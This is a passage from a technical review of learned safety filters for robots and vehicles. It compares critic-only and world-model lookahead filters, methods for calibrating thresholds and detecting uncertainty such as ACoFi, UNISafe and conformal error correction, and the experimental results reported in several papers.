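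The paper also states that each stored transition includes a next action from the same policy. If the training target uses that action instead of the safest one, the critic scores a nominal action too low wherever the nominal policy would later act unsafely. The filter would then be more conservative than necessary.

The test of the mixture used a Franka arm, a research robot with seven joints, whose gripper already held the closed end of an open bag of sweets. A fixed motion lifted the bag diagonally. Without a filter, this spilled the sweets every time. A switching filter with a plain threshold stopped nearly all movement. LatentCBF blocked the lift but let the arm slide the bag along the table. With a critic that had learned only from the fallback policy, the same smooth filter moved the arm erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

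The paper plots ten trajectories per method, so the 20% spill rate probably means two spills. Even if LatentCBF had none, both spills would fall on the other filter by chance about a quarter of the time if the two filters were equally safe. The erratic motion is stronger evidence that the scores were wrong.

A filter that searches for a substitute action is especially vulnerable to such errors. On the arm, the search scores 7,600 candidates, 400 on each of 19 lines through the action space, and most of the lines start at the nominal or the fallback action. Suppose the critic wrongly approves 1% of unsafe actions. A filter that checks a single unsafe action would let it through 1% of the time. But if all 7,600 candidates in the search were unsafe, about 76 would pass, and the filter would pick the one closest to the nominal action.

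One-step lookahead should avoid much of this fault, because it scores the fallback policy's action instead of the nominal one. The imagined trajectories also start from recordings that include the nominal policy's attempts, so the critic was trained on many of the states that policy reaches. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues did not run a lookahead filter with the unmixed critic, so this remains an inference. Their smooth filter could not use lookahead anyway, because it scores too many candidates. Mixing the training data does not add computing time on the robot.

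Sue and colleagues trained their critic on the same rollouts as a task policy, so its training data included task-directed actions from the start. They then tested the filter on four policies not used in its training, in a simulated car that steers around a forbidden disc. Three of the policies, including one that acted at random, had no violations. The fourth stayed safe in 98.8% of episodes, and Sue and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to randomness in the filter's replacement actions. The test shows that a critic can generalise to unfamiliar policies, but it is easier to cover all the steering angles of a car than all the motions of a seven-jointed arm.

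### Scores that saturate

A critic can also give uninformative scores because its margin function is a classifier trained on safe and failure labels. The classifier's output jumps at the edge of the failure set and barely changes elsewhere, so the safety value does the same.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues demonstrated this without a learned critic or world model by solving the recursion for the safety value on a grid, for a car with known equations of motion. With a classifier-like margin, all the steering actions they sampled had similarly high scores. With a smooth margin, about half of the actions scored visibly lower.

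Saturation therefore hurts both kinds of filter. Even with a perfect prediction of the next state, the lookahead filter would compute V(z′) from the same margin function and get the same flat scores. A plain threshold suffers less than a smooth condition because it only needs the score to be on the correct side of the jump, but it gets no early warning.

The smooth condition stops working if, for example, every score is close to 0.75 or −0.75. With ε = 0.2 and V(z) = 0.75, it requires a score of at least 0.585 for α = 0.7 and 0.72 for α = 0.95. No score falls between these two thresholds, so both settings allow the same actions. The filter allows every action until the last safe moment and then has to change the action sharply.

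The remedy uses the same labels but adds a gradient penalty to the classifier's training. One part of the loss pushes the output up on safe images and down on failures. A second part penalises the classifier if its slope differs from a small target value at random points on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one. A third part keeps the output's sign correct, so that zero still separates failures from safe states.

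Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated car whose observations show it and two round obstacles from above. The penalty reduced the largest one-step change in the margin during a trajectory from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. The classifier's overall error rate also fell, from 3.1% to 1.6% of states. But the dangerous errors, in which it classified a failure as safe, rose from 0.63% to 1.0% of states. Failures made up about 14% of the states, so the classifier missed about 7% of them with the penalty and about 5% without it.

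The team then ran 100 trajectories with each filter. The nominal policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, and without a filter it avoided collisions in 41% of trajectories. The override size below is the average change to the turn rate at the steps where the filter intervened. The turn rate can range from −2 to 2.

| Margin function | Switching filter: override size | Smooth filter: override size | Reduction | Trajectories without collision, both filters |
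|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 1.5 | 1.3 | 13% | 97% |
| With gradient penalty | 2.0 | 1.1 | 45% | 100% |

The reductions of 45% and 13%, both at α = 0.95, each compare the smooth filter with the switching filter that uses the same critic. Much of the difference between the two percentages arises because the gradient penalty made the switching filter's overrides larger. At the same α, the smooth filter's override size was 1.3 with the plain classifier and 1.1 with the penalty, a reduction of about 15%. At α = 0.7, it was 1.3 with either critic. Changing α therefore made no difference with the plain classifier, as in the example above, but the penalty let the designer use α to adjust the filter.

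The benefit was much larger on the real arm. The nominal policy had learned from 215 demonstrations, some of which grasped the bag safely at its open end and others unsafely at its closed end. The team chose one starting position from which the policy always grasped unsafely, one from which it always grasped safely and one from which it did either. They ran each filter 20 times from each position. A trial counted as a success if the arm lifted the bag without a spill, and as a stall if it spilled nothing but never lifted the bag.

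| Filter | Success, unsafe start | Success, safe start | Success, mixed start | Success, all trials | Spills, all trials | Stalls, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Switching, with gradient penalty | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Smooth, plain classifier | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Smooth, with gradient penalty (LatentCBF) | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

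All three filters prevented every spill, so the rise from 38% to 80% is a gain in task completion, not safety. The smooth margin and the smooth search helped only when combined. The switching filter had the smoother margin but still stalled because it could only replace an action outright. The smooth filter with the plain classifier could choose among thousands of substitutes, but its scores did little to distinguish those that would lead to a good grasp.

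Most of the improvement came from the unsafe starting position, where LatentCBF succeeded in all 20 trials and the smooth filter with the plain classifier succeeded in none. From the mixed position, they succeeded in 8 and 3 of 20 trials, a difference that could be due to chance. In that position, LatentCBF sometimes moved the arm into situations unlike the demonstrations, where the arm was safe but the nominal policy could no longer finish the task.

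### A threshold that no longer marks the boundary

In theory the right threshold is zero, but training can move the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Sue and colleagues' critic estimates a sum of rewards. Each safe step earns the distance from the failure set divided by the largest possible distance, and the penalty for failing makes the value negative for every state from which failure is unavoidable.

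An episode ends as soon as the system fails, so the critic never trains on transitions inside the failure set. Sue and colleagues add a loss term that pulls the value of failed states towards its theoretical minimum. A neural network fitted to samples still smooths the step between safe and doomed states, which moves the point where the score crosses zero. If the learned values keep the right order, with higher values deeper inside the safe region, some other threshold still separates the two groups. That threshold can be large because the scores are sums of rewards, which can reach 100 for γ = 0.99.

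They tested this on three systems:

- **Double integrator.** A point moves along a line under a limited acceleration and has to stay within 2 metres of the centre and below 3 m/s. The true safe set has a known formula. At a threshold of 0, the learned safe set lay entirely inside the true one. Raising the threshold to 90 shrank it further, so this critic was already conservative without any tuning.
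- **Dubins car.** A search over thresholds settled on 67.38, which gave no violations in any of ten training runs. The average return was 7.1, compared with 46.4 for the unfiltered policy, which stayed safe in only 1.7% of episodes. Two other methods without violations had returns of 2.8 and −2.1. Higher thresholds made the car safer and lowered its return.
- **Soft robotic limb.** Four metal coils bend a silicone limb by contracting when heated, and the filter had to keep the bend below 30 degrees. The critic trained in a simulator that the team had fitted to recorded motion, with a typical error of about 15 degrees, half the permitted bend. A threshold of 90 kept the real limb inside the limit while the task controller tried to leave it, but the filter was very conservative.

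The results for the three thresholds show that a designer cannot know the right value before testing the trained critic. Testing a threshold that is too low causes violations, which are harmless in simulation but may break a real robot. Designers must make a similar choice for critics that estimate a failure probability, such as SQRL's.

One-step lookahead would not fix a misplaced threshold. If the critic scores every state 0.1 too high, V(z′) is also 0.1 too high. For the soft limb, lookahead would also have needed a dynamics model, and the best one available was the simulator that had caused the critic's errors.

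### Adjusting the threshold during operation

ACoFi, the filter of Huriot and colleagues, raises the score it requires by a safety allowance q, which depends on the critic's past errors. After each action, the filter applies the discounted safety update to the new observation. If the original score was higher than the result, the filter records the difference as an overestimate, and otherwise it records zero. It then sets q so that a chosen share of the past overestimates are smaller than it.

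The share comes from adaptive conformal inference. A miss is an overestimate larger than q. The designer picks a target miss rate, and the filter keeps a working rate that starts near the target. With a target of 20% and a learning rate of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. A lower working rate means a larger q, so a run of misses makes the filter stricter. If the working rate falls close to zero, q becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over.

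This update guarantees that the average miss rate approaches the target, whatever the data look like. If the working rate starts at 20%, the average after T steps is within 17/T of the target, so after 600 steps it is at most 22.8%.

ACoFi's guarantee concerns the critic's own later scores, not collisions. The method detects a critic whose successive scores contradict one another, but not one that is wrong in the same way at both steps, at least until the margin drops. Huriot and colleagues also write that, with a target miss rate of 20%, at least 80% of the nominal policy's steps will meet the safety condition in the long run. Their theorem is weaker than this because it counts misses as a share of all steps. If the fallback policy controls 42% of 1,000 steps, all 200 permitted misses could fall on the nominal policy's 580 steps, giving it a miss rate of 34%.

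Their first experiment used a Dubins car with a DINO-WM encoder. They trained the critic with the true distance to the nearest obstacle as its margin, so saturation was not a factor. The team did 16 runs of about 600 steps each, and also ran tests in which speed or steering varied randomly by up to 100%. They counted a step as unsafe if the learned safety value was 0.1 or below.

| Car's dynamics | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
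|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both random | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold in every case, and the car always reached its goal. But it used the fallback policy more often, about twice as often when the dynamics matched the training data, so a higher fixed threshold might have done as well. ACoFi's rule also cancels the discounting offset, which the fixed threshold does not. With γ = 0.98 and an obstacle 5 units away, this correction alone raises the required score from 0.1 to about 0.2. The experiments do not separate the effect of the correction from that of the adaptation.

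The results from CarGoal, the simulated arena with hazards, are better evidence for adapting the threshold. With a target miss rate of 40%, ACoFi had 44 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run, compared with 140 for the fixed threshold. It also used the fallback policy slightly less (416 steps against 435) and reached slightly more goals (1.32 against 1.16), so the reduction in unsafe steps did not come from intervening more often. At a target of 10%, unsafe steps fell to 20 and goals to 0.80. Both filters were very conservative, since the unfiltered policy reached 5.92 goals per run.

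Looking ahead would not provide the same correction, because a predicted state cannot show that the prediction or the critic is wrong. A lookahead filter can apply the same statistical method once the real observation arrives, as *When World Models Lie* does for errors in the world model. Either type of filter can detect an error only after the robot has acted, so the adjustment may come too late to prevent the first large mistake.

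### Replacing the critic's score with an exact rollout

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a safety critic and a fallback policy for a small simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. One filter judged actions with the learned safety value. Another used Bastani's rollout check instead of the critic's score, with a stopped car as the safe end state. The rollouts ran in the environment itself, so the model was exact.

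The filter with the learned value let some violations through, which the paper attributes to approximation error, but it had fewer violations than two standard training methods without a filter. The filter with the rollout had none in either of two tasks, over five training runs each. The fallback policy comes from the same kind of training as the critic and may also be imperfect, but it is safe to rely on if the filter checks that it works from the next state. One-step lookahead does not offer this protection because it still ends with a critic's score. The rollout filter's result also depends on an exact model and a known safe end state, and a robot that handles a bag of sweets has neither.

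### Newer filters without a dynamics model

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) introduced the smooth condition that LatentCBF later adapted to camera images. Its filter picks the action closest to the driver's input that satisfies Q(z,a) ≥ αV(z). Lidard and colleagues describe it as the first control barrier filter that needs no dynamics model in training or at run time. If Q is exact and undiscounted, Q(z,a) is the lower of the present margin and the next state's value. The present margin is never below V(z), so the condition holds exactly when the next value is at least αV(z). A safe state therefore leads to another safe state, and the fallback action always satisfies the condition. Like the earlier guarantees, this one fails if the learned critic is wrong.

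The team tested the filter in a racing simulator with 83 drivers. The critic took 133 numbers as input rather than images, including speed, tyre slip and the distance to the track's edge. Its margin was the distance to the edge or to the nearest opponent, so the margin did not saturate. Training took more than three weeks and 12.8 million steps. To give the critic examples of danger, the team accelerated the car with a racing policy and then pushed it into risky situations with random and adversarial manoeuvres.

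Drivers left the track less often with the smooth filter than with no assistance. The smooth filter had slightly fewer failures than a switching filter with the same critic, but the difference was not statistically significant. It intervened more often than the switching filter (30.3% of the time against 19.7%) but changed the driver's input less (0.184 on average against 0.305). Drivers reported feeling more in control. As on the robot arm, smooth intervention improved task performance and the driver's experience more than it improved safety. Neither filter significantly reduced collisions with the opponent, possibly because the critic had learned to treat the other car as part of the environment rather than as an adversary.

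*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method to disturbances such as wind or a slippery road. The critic takes the disturbance as another input, and the filter requires the condition to hold under the worst disturbance. The filter still needs no equations of motion, but it has to search for that disturbance at run time, and its guarantee again assumes an exact safety value.

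The filter of Yin and colleagues has no run-time critic, so it avoids the faults of one. It solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest action to the proposed one that satisfies linear constraints. In a conventional predictive filter, an engineer derives these constraints from the equations of motion, but Yin and colleagues learn them by reinforcement learning, with penalties for violations and for unnecessary changes to the action.

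Noise was added to the controller of a simulated cart that balances a pole. At the strongest noise level, 85% of the steps violated the limits without a filter, and 9.6% did with an ordinary neural network as the filter. With the learned optimisation problem as the filter, there were no violations in 100 episodes, although it changed the actions by about the same total amount as the ordinary network. The conventional predictive filter failed because its solver found no solution.

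The method can also certify that the filter will keep the system safe from every state in a given region. The certificate assumes linear dynamics and uses the system's matrices, so verifying the filter requires a model even though training and running it do not. It also assumes that the solver runs to convergence, so it does not cover the fast version that stops after about ten iterations. The experiments count violations but do not compute the certificate for any of the trained filters.

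## Experiments on errors in the world model

A world model learns from recordings, so its predictions are least reliable for actions and events that the recordings lack. These errors affect every lookahead filter and every critic trained in imagination. Depending on what the recordings lack, a filter may refuse safe actions or accept dangerous ones.

### Missing actions and missing failures

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested a missing action with a simulated Dubins car, which can go straight, turn left or turn right and has to avoid a round obstacle. They first trained a world model on 2,000 drives with random steering, then trained the critic in imagination. The learned safety value had the same sign as the exact solution for 97.6% of states. It wrongly marked 2.1% of states as unsafe and 0.3% as safe.

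They then trained a second world model on drives that only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter marked a state as unsafe whenever the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle. Since the recordings contained no right turns, the critic never learned that turning right could avoid it.

A world model trained without examples of a failure can make that failure look safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When the world model generated such a drive, the imagined car entered the rectangle and then jumped to a safe position outside it. A critic trained on this drive learns to rate entering the rectangle as safe.

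The error can make a state look safer or less safe than it is because the safety value depends on the best available action. Suppose a car is near an obstacle, and the next state's safety value would be −0.3 if it went straight, −0.1 if it turned left and 0.4 if it turned right. The state is safe because of the right turn. If the training data has no right turns, the best value is −0.1 and the state looks unsafe. If a wall blocks the right turn, the state is unsafe, but it looks safe if the world model wrongly predicts that going straight leads to open road with a value of 0.6.

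Because a filter rates a state by the maximum value over actions, errors make it too lax more easily than too cautious. Overestimating the outcome of one action is enough to make an unsafe state look safe, whereas a safe state looks unsafe only if the outcome of every action that would save the car is underestimated. Training also pushes the fallback policy towards the overestimated action, so the filter may intervene when it should but choose a dangerous replacement.

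Removing the prediction step at run time would not have helped in the test with the missing right turns, because the unsafe set came from safety values of encoded camera images, with no prediction of the next state. In states where V(z) is negative, Q(z,a) is negative for every action, so a critic-only filter with the same critic would also refuse every action.

### Treating disagreement as a failure

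UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, makes the robot avoid situations where the world model's predictions are unreliable. They train small networks (five for the robot tasks, ten for the car) to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce.

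Each network predicts an average and a spread, so the filter can distinguish disagreement between networks from ordinary randomness. The filter scores disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones. Suppose two networks each predict a single number. If both predict 10 with the same spread, the score is 0, however large the spread. If one predicts 10 and the other 14, both with a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. With a standard deviation of 4, the same gap gives only 0.12 because the predictions largely overlap.

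The designer also needs a limit above which a transition counts as out of distribution. For the block task below, Seo and colleagues set it by conformal calibration on 100 held-out recordings. For each recording, they found the score that 95% of its steps stayed below, then took the 96th smallest of these 100 values as the limit. With a probability of at least 95%, at least 95% of the steps in a new recording from the same source stay below the limit. This controls false alarms on familiar data but does not bound the share of unfamiliar transitions that go undetected.

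UNISafe then replaces the margin function with

min{ l(z), κ (u_max − u) }

where u is the disagreement, u_max is the limit and κ is a positive scaling factor. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the limit. Seo and colleagues train the critic in imagination as before, so it learns to avoid states from which the robot cannot escape both known failures and unfamiliar territory. At run time the filter refuses an action if the disagreement exceeds the limit or the predicted next state has too low a safety value. If even the fallback action exceeds the limit, the robot can stop and wait for a person.

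#### Results for the car

In one test, none of the 1,000 recorded drives entered the failure set, so the filter had to infer danger from disagreement alone. It classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe states correctly. When Seo and colleagues raised the limit on disagreement by 0.3, the filter marked 56% of unsafe states as safe.

Another method checked only whether the predicted latent state looked unfamiliar, without considering the action that led to it. This method marked 44% of unsafe states as safe, because the world model tends to predict a familiar-looking state even when the transition is unfamiliar, as with the car that jumped out of the rectangle.

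A further test shows how many recorded failures a filter needs before disagreement stops being useful. The data were 1,000 drives that avoided the unsafe set of a round obstacle, plus a varying number of random drives. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states. The plain lookahead filter is that of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy.

| Random drives added | Recorded states in the failure set | Plain lookahead filter | UNISafe |
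|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

With 500 random drives, the recordings covered the failures well enough that UNISafe had no advantage. The plain filter dropped from 84% to 75% when the number of random drives increased from 50 to 100, which suggests that results also vary considerably between training runs.

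With 50 random drives, the plain filter marked 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe marked 5%. Seo and colleagues also ran both filters' fallback policies from 181 difficult starting states, in which the car was still safe but faced the obstacle. The plain filter's policy avoided a collision in 63% of them and UNISafe's in 82%.

#### Results for robot arms

In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recorded attempts. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

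| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Critic trained on recordings, without imagination | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Plain lookahead filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the plain filter but intervened five times as often. The simpler score, which does not separate disagreement from randomness, made the filter stop the arm in many situations where the model had enough data.

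Seo and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the scores of actions missing from the recordings, to train a critic without imagination. This critic avoids the world model's wrong predictions, but it allowed about as many failures as the plain lookahead filter because the recordings still contained too little information about dangerous states. Conservative Q-learning also shifts the safety scores, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the team had to choose a threshold using calibration data.

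With a different nominal policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, the failure rate was 44% without a filter, 51% with the plain filter and 15% with UNISafe. But with UNISafe, the share of unfinished attempts rose from 4% to 28%.

Seo and colleagues then tested a real arm on the game of Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower without toppling it. The world model learned from 720 recordings, only 90 of which showed a collapse. The team replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. With the plain filter, 82% of the replays still ended in a collapse, compared with 8% under UNISafe. This was even though the team gave the plain filter a higher threshold (0.2 against 0.05) because its safety values were inflated. The replayed sequences had all been failures, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe interrupts good play.

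### Wrong predictions in familiar situations

Disagreement indicates a lack of data but does not detect predictions that are wrong for other reasons. Cao and Bansal showed this in September 2026 with a car on a slippery surface. They trained a DreamerV3 world model on 1,500 drives at normal speed, then added a region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They compared four filters: the plain lookahead filter, UNISafe, ACoFi and their own.

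The three existing filters let the car collide. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its limit until the collision. On a map of the score over positions and headings, the slippery region looked the same as the rest of the road. Suppose the car moved 5 centimetres per step in every training drive and now moves 7.5. Its position, heading and steering action are all similar to those in training, so every network predicts 5 centimetres. Their disagreement is nearly zero even though each prediction is wrong by 2.5 centimetres.

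ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the region. The score rises only if the critic rates the next state as more dangerous than expected, and here the critic rated the new states as no more dangerous than the old ones. Both ratings came from a critic trained in the same world model, so they matched and were both wrong.

ACoFi scores the proposed action without predicting its outcome, yet the car still collided. This is direct evidence that relying only on the critic for the decision does not remove model errors. At 1.5 times the speed and the same turning rate, the car's turning circle is 1.5 times as wide, so the true unsafe set is larger than the one the critic learned. Skipping the prediction does not correct the critic, which was trained with the narrower turning circle.

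#### Correcting for observed errors

The filter of Cao and Bansal measures the model's error directly. At each step, it does the following:

1. The encoder computes the latent state from the new images, and the filter measures its distance from the state that the model had predicted.
2. Adaptive conformal inference, the method ACoFi uses for its safety allowance, converts past distances into a radius. The target is that at most 20% of the errors exceed it.
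3. The transition function predicts the next latent state for the proposed action.
4. The filter searches the latent states within the radius of this prediction for the lowest safety value. It accepts the action if that value is above the threshold.

In the slippery region, the observed error rose sharply. The radius grew, the lowest safety value fell, and the fallback policy steered away in time. The filter starts with the largest permitted radius and reduces it as evidence accumulates that the predictions are accurate.

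The radius needs an upper limit because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to any physical situation. Cao and Bansal set this limit from held-out recordings with the same two-stage calibration as UNISafe. They prove that, with a chosen probability, the share of steps whose error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + 17/T

where α is the target rate of 20%, α_traj is the share of steps that the calibration allows above the upper limit, and T is the number of steps. (The 17 follows from their target rate and learning rate.) For the real robot, α_traj was 25% and the chosen probability was 75%. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, the bound is therefore 20% + 25% + 11% = 56%. More than half of the errors could exceed the radius without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which a slippery floor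 or a fallback manoeuvre can violate.

The action may be unsafe even if the real state lies within the radius, because the search relies on the values of a critic that learned from the faulty model. In the slippery region, the search allows for error in the predicted next position, but the critic still values the possible positions based on the normal turning circle. A larger radius can compensate for this only by making the filter more cautious overall.

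#### Simulated arm and real robot

Cao and Bansal next simulated an arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model and the margin function on 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which failed. In one example, the plain lookahead filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the new filter intervened earlier. When the team decoded the worst latent state from the new filter's search into an image, it showed the vase toppling.

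The experiments also included two deliberate faults. In one, the world model's time step was twice or half the normal 0.1 seconds, and in the other, the images were delayed by two or four steps. Under these faults, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished, because it repeatedly classified the situation as out of distribution and handed control to the fallback policy until the arm stalled. The new filter also left more attempts unfinished than it did without the faults, because the nominal policy had never learned to resume the task after an intervention.

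UNISafe was therefore too lax on the slippery road and too cautious with the arm. Cao and Bansal suggest that the arm's larger action space and varied contacts made disagreement more common. The share of unfamiliar situations in a task depends on the recordings, so a designer cannot infer UNISafe's behaviour in one task from its results in another.

The final test used a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. They then replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recorded action sequences through each of the four filters under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. A good filter should prevent the failures and leave the successful sequences intact.

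- **Familiar conditions.** All four filters rescued a substantial number of the failed sequences.
- **Forceful throw.** The arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. The plain filter and ACoFi prevented few of these failures. UNISafe and the new filter rescued many.
- **Delayed images.** The world model received images that were ten steps old, or two thirds of a second at 15 steps per second. The new filter still rescued many sequences, while the best of the others rescued half as many.

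The throw was an unfamiliar action, so the networks in UNISafe disagreed about it before the arm carried it out. The delayed images probably looked normal, so the networks made the same wrong prediction. A filter could use both disagreement, which is available in advance, and observed error, which reveals faults that disagreement misses.

Replaying recorded actions makes the comparison fair, but those actions do not respond to the filter's interventions, so UNISafe could not stall here as it did in simulation. With 20 sequences in each group, modest differences between filters could be due to chance.

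A critic-only filter could also monitor prediction errors by running the transition function on the executed action and comparing the result with the next observation. This adds little computing time for a Dreamer-type model. The filter would also need a rule for lowering its scores when the errors grow, and Cao and Bansal tested their rule only with lookahead.

### Does uncertainty predict danger?

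The experiments above give conflicting results on whether uncertainty is a useful warning. Three 2026 papers on the same question outside safety filters also reach different answers. One examines whether uncertainty predicts a collision, another the error of a long rollout, and the third the visual quality of a generated video.

#### Uncertainty and collisions

In one experiment, penalising uncertainty seemed to increase collisions. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot perceives them with lidar, which measures distances in many directions. At each step, a planner samples 50 sequences of ten actions, predicts their outcomes with a learned model and chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. The cost is mainly the predicted distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term. Wang compared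 four risk terms over 200 episodes each. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Weight of the risk term | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Predicted time to collision | Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Wang attributes the increase to where the model is uncertain. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative (−0.06), because the model could predict an obstacle's motion once the robot had seen it. Uncertainty was highest in open areas with few recordings. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore choose a predictable path close to an obstacle.

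The rise in the collision rate from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes. If the two sets of episodes were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence that the penalty did harm is moderate. The evidence that it failed to help is stronger, since every other risk term reduced collisions substantially.

The result doesn't contradict UNISafe, because Wang's planner relied on uncertainty alone to avoid collisions, while UNISafe takes the lower of the failure margin and the uncertainty margin. Seo and colleagues also found that an uncertainty penalty on its own is a poor safeguard. Their policy for the block task, trained with rewards reduced in proportion to disagreement, failed in 63% of attempts. Adding UNISafe as a filter cut failures to 26%.

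With Wang's other risk terms, the planner still depends on a model. It predicts the robot's future positions and measures their distance to the obstacles, which it assumes stay where the sensor last detected them. The risk terms change only how the planner judges those positions. In safety-filter terms, Wang's results support using a good margin function, but they do not show that prediction is unnecessary. Wang also limits the claim to systems with hidden information and abrupt failures, and did not test camera images.

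#### Uncertainty over long rollouts

Disagreement can also become less informative as a rollout continues. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, to study the recurrent type of world model used in Dreamer. They trained five networks to predict the next latent state and generated 50-step rollouts. To measure the true error, they ran the same actions in the simulator and compared body positions.

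When rollouts began in unfamiliar states, disagreement between the networks started high and quickly fell to the level seen for familiar states, but the error kept growing. When rollouts began in familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout while the error also grew. Plots of the latent states suggest that rollouts drift towards regions with many recordings, where the networks agree, even if the real system would go elsewhere. Berger and colleagues present the plots as observations, not proof of the mechanism. In a model that predicted a low-dimensional physical state instead of a latent one, an unfamiliar start led to unstable predictions and high disagreement.

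The rollouts also overestimated rewards, probably because the familiar regions came from successful behaviour. A critic trained on such rollouts could learn safety values that are too high, although Berger and colleagues did not train one.

UNISafe has some protection against this drift because it records the lowest margin in a trajectory. Suppose an imagined trajectory has margins of 0.8, −0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the −0.5 comes from one step with high disagreement. UNISafe records −0.5, even if the later states look familiar. A filter that checked only the disagreement at the last step would miss the problem. One-step lookahead avoids the drift at run time because it measures disagreement immediately, before a rollout can return to familiar states. Neither method protects against errors that accumulate while every step looks familiar, which may happen during the 20 to 30 imagined steps that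 Seo and colleagues used to train their critics.

#### Uncertainty and video quality

The most favourable evidence comes from Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on recordings of 200 simulated tasks. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination, meaning a plausible-looking prediction that does not match reality:

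- The encoder and decoder misrepresent the current scene. For example, the model reconstructed a new maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The model ignores the action and predicts the same future whatever the robot does.
- The rollout departs from reality, as when a ball in the game of Pong jumps back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang's three warning signals need no labels and no extra networks. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts during the model's step-by-step generation, and the third is how much it varies between random seeds. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because motion raises all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences, the absolute correlation between each signal and the quality of the generated video was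 about 0.80.

They also tested how well the signals identify hallucination, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The signals scored between 0.87 and 0.94. But the amount of motion alone scored 0.93 for detecting rollouts that departed from reality, almost the same as the best signal. The signals had a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions, where they scored 0.87 to 0.89 and motion alone scored 0.80.

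These scores compare task averages, so they show that the signals can identify tasks the model handles badly, but a safety filter has to compare actions within one task. Hansen and Wang also measure quality over the whole image, where a small object close to the robot has little influence on the score. Their results support using uncertainty to find gaps in the data, but they don't show that it can warn of a collision in the next second.

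The reconstructed maze also suggests a weakness in measuring errors from observations. If the encoder represents a new scene as a familiar one, the world model may correctly predict the next latent state of that familiar scene. The predicted and observed latent states then agree, so the filter of Cao and Bansal would detect little error even though both states misrepresent the real walls.

#### Repairing the model with more data

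Hansen and Wang also used their first signal to choose which new data to collect. They used the model to search for actions whose predicted outcomes had a high hallucination score, then carried out those actions in the simulator. With 50 such trajectories for each of ten unseen tasks, the planner's performance rose from 0.28 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Expert demonstrations and human play each raised it to 0.36.

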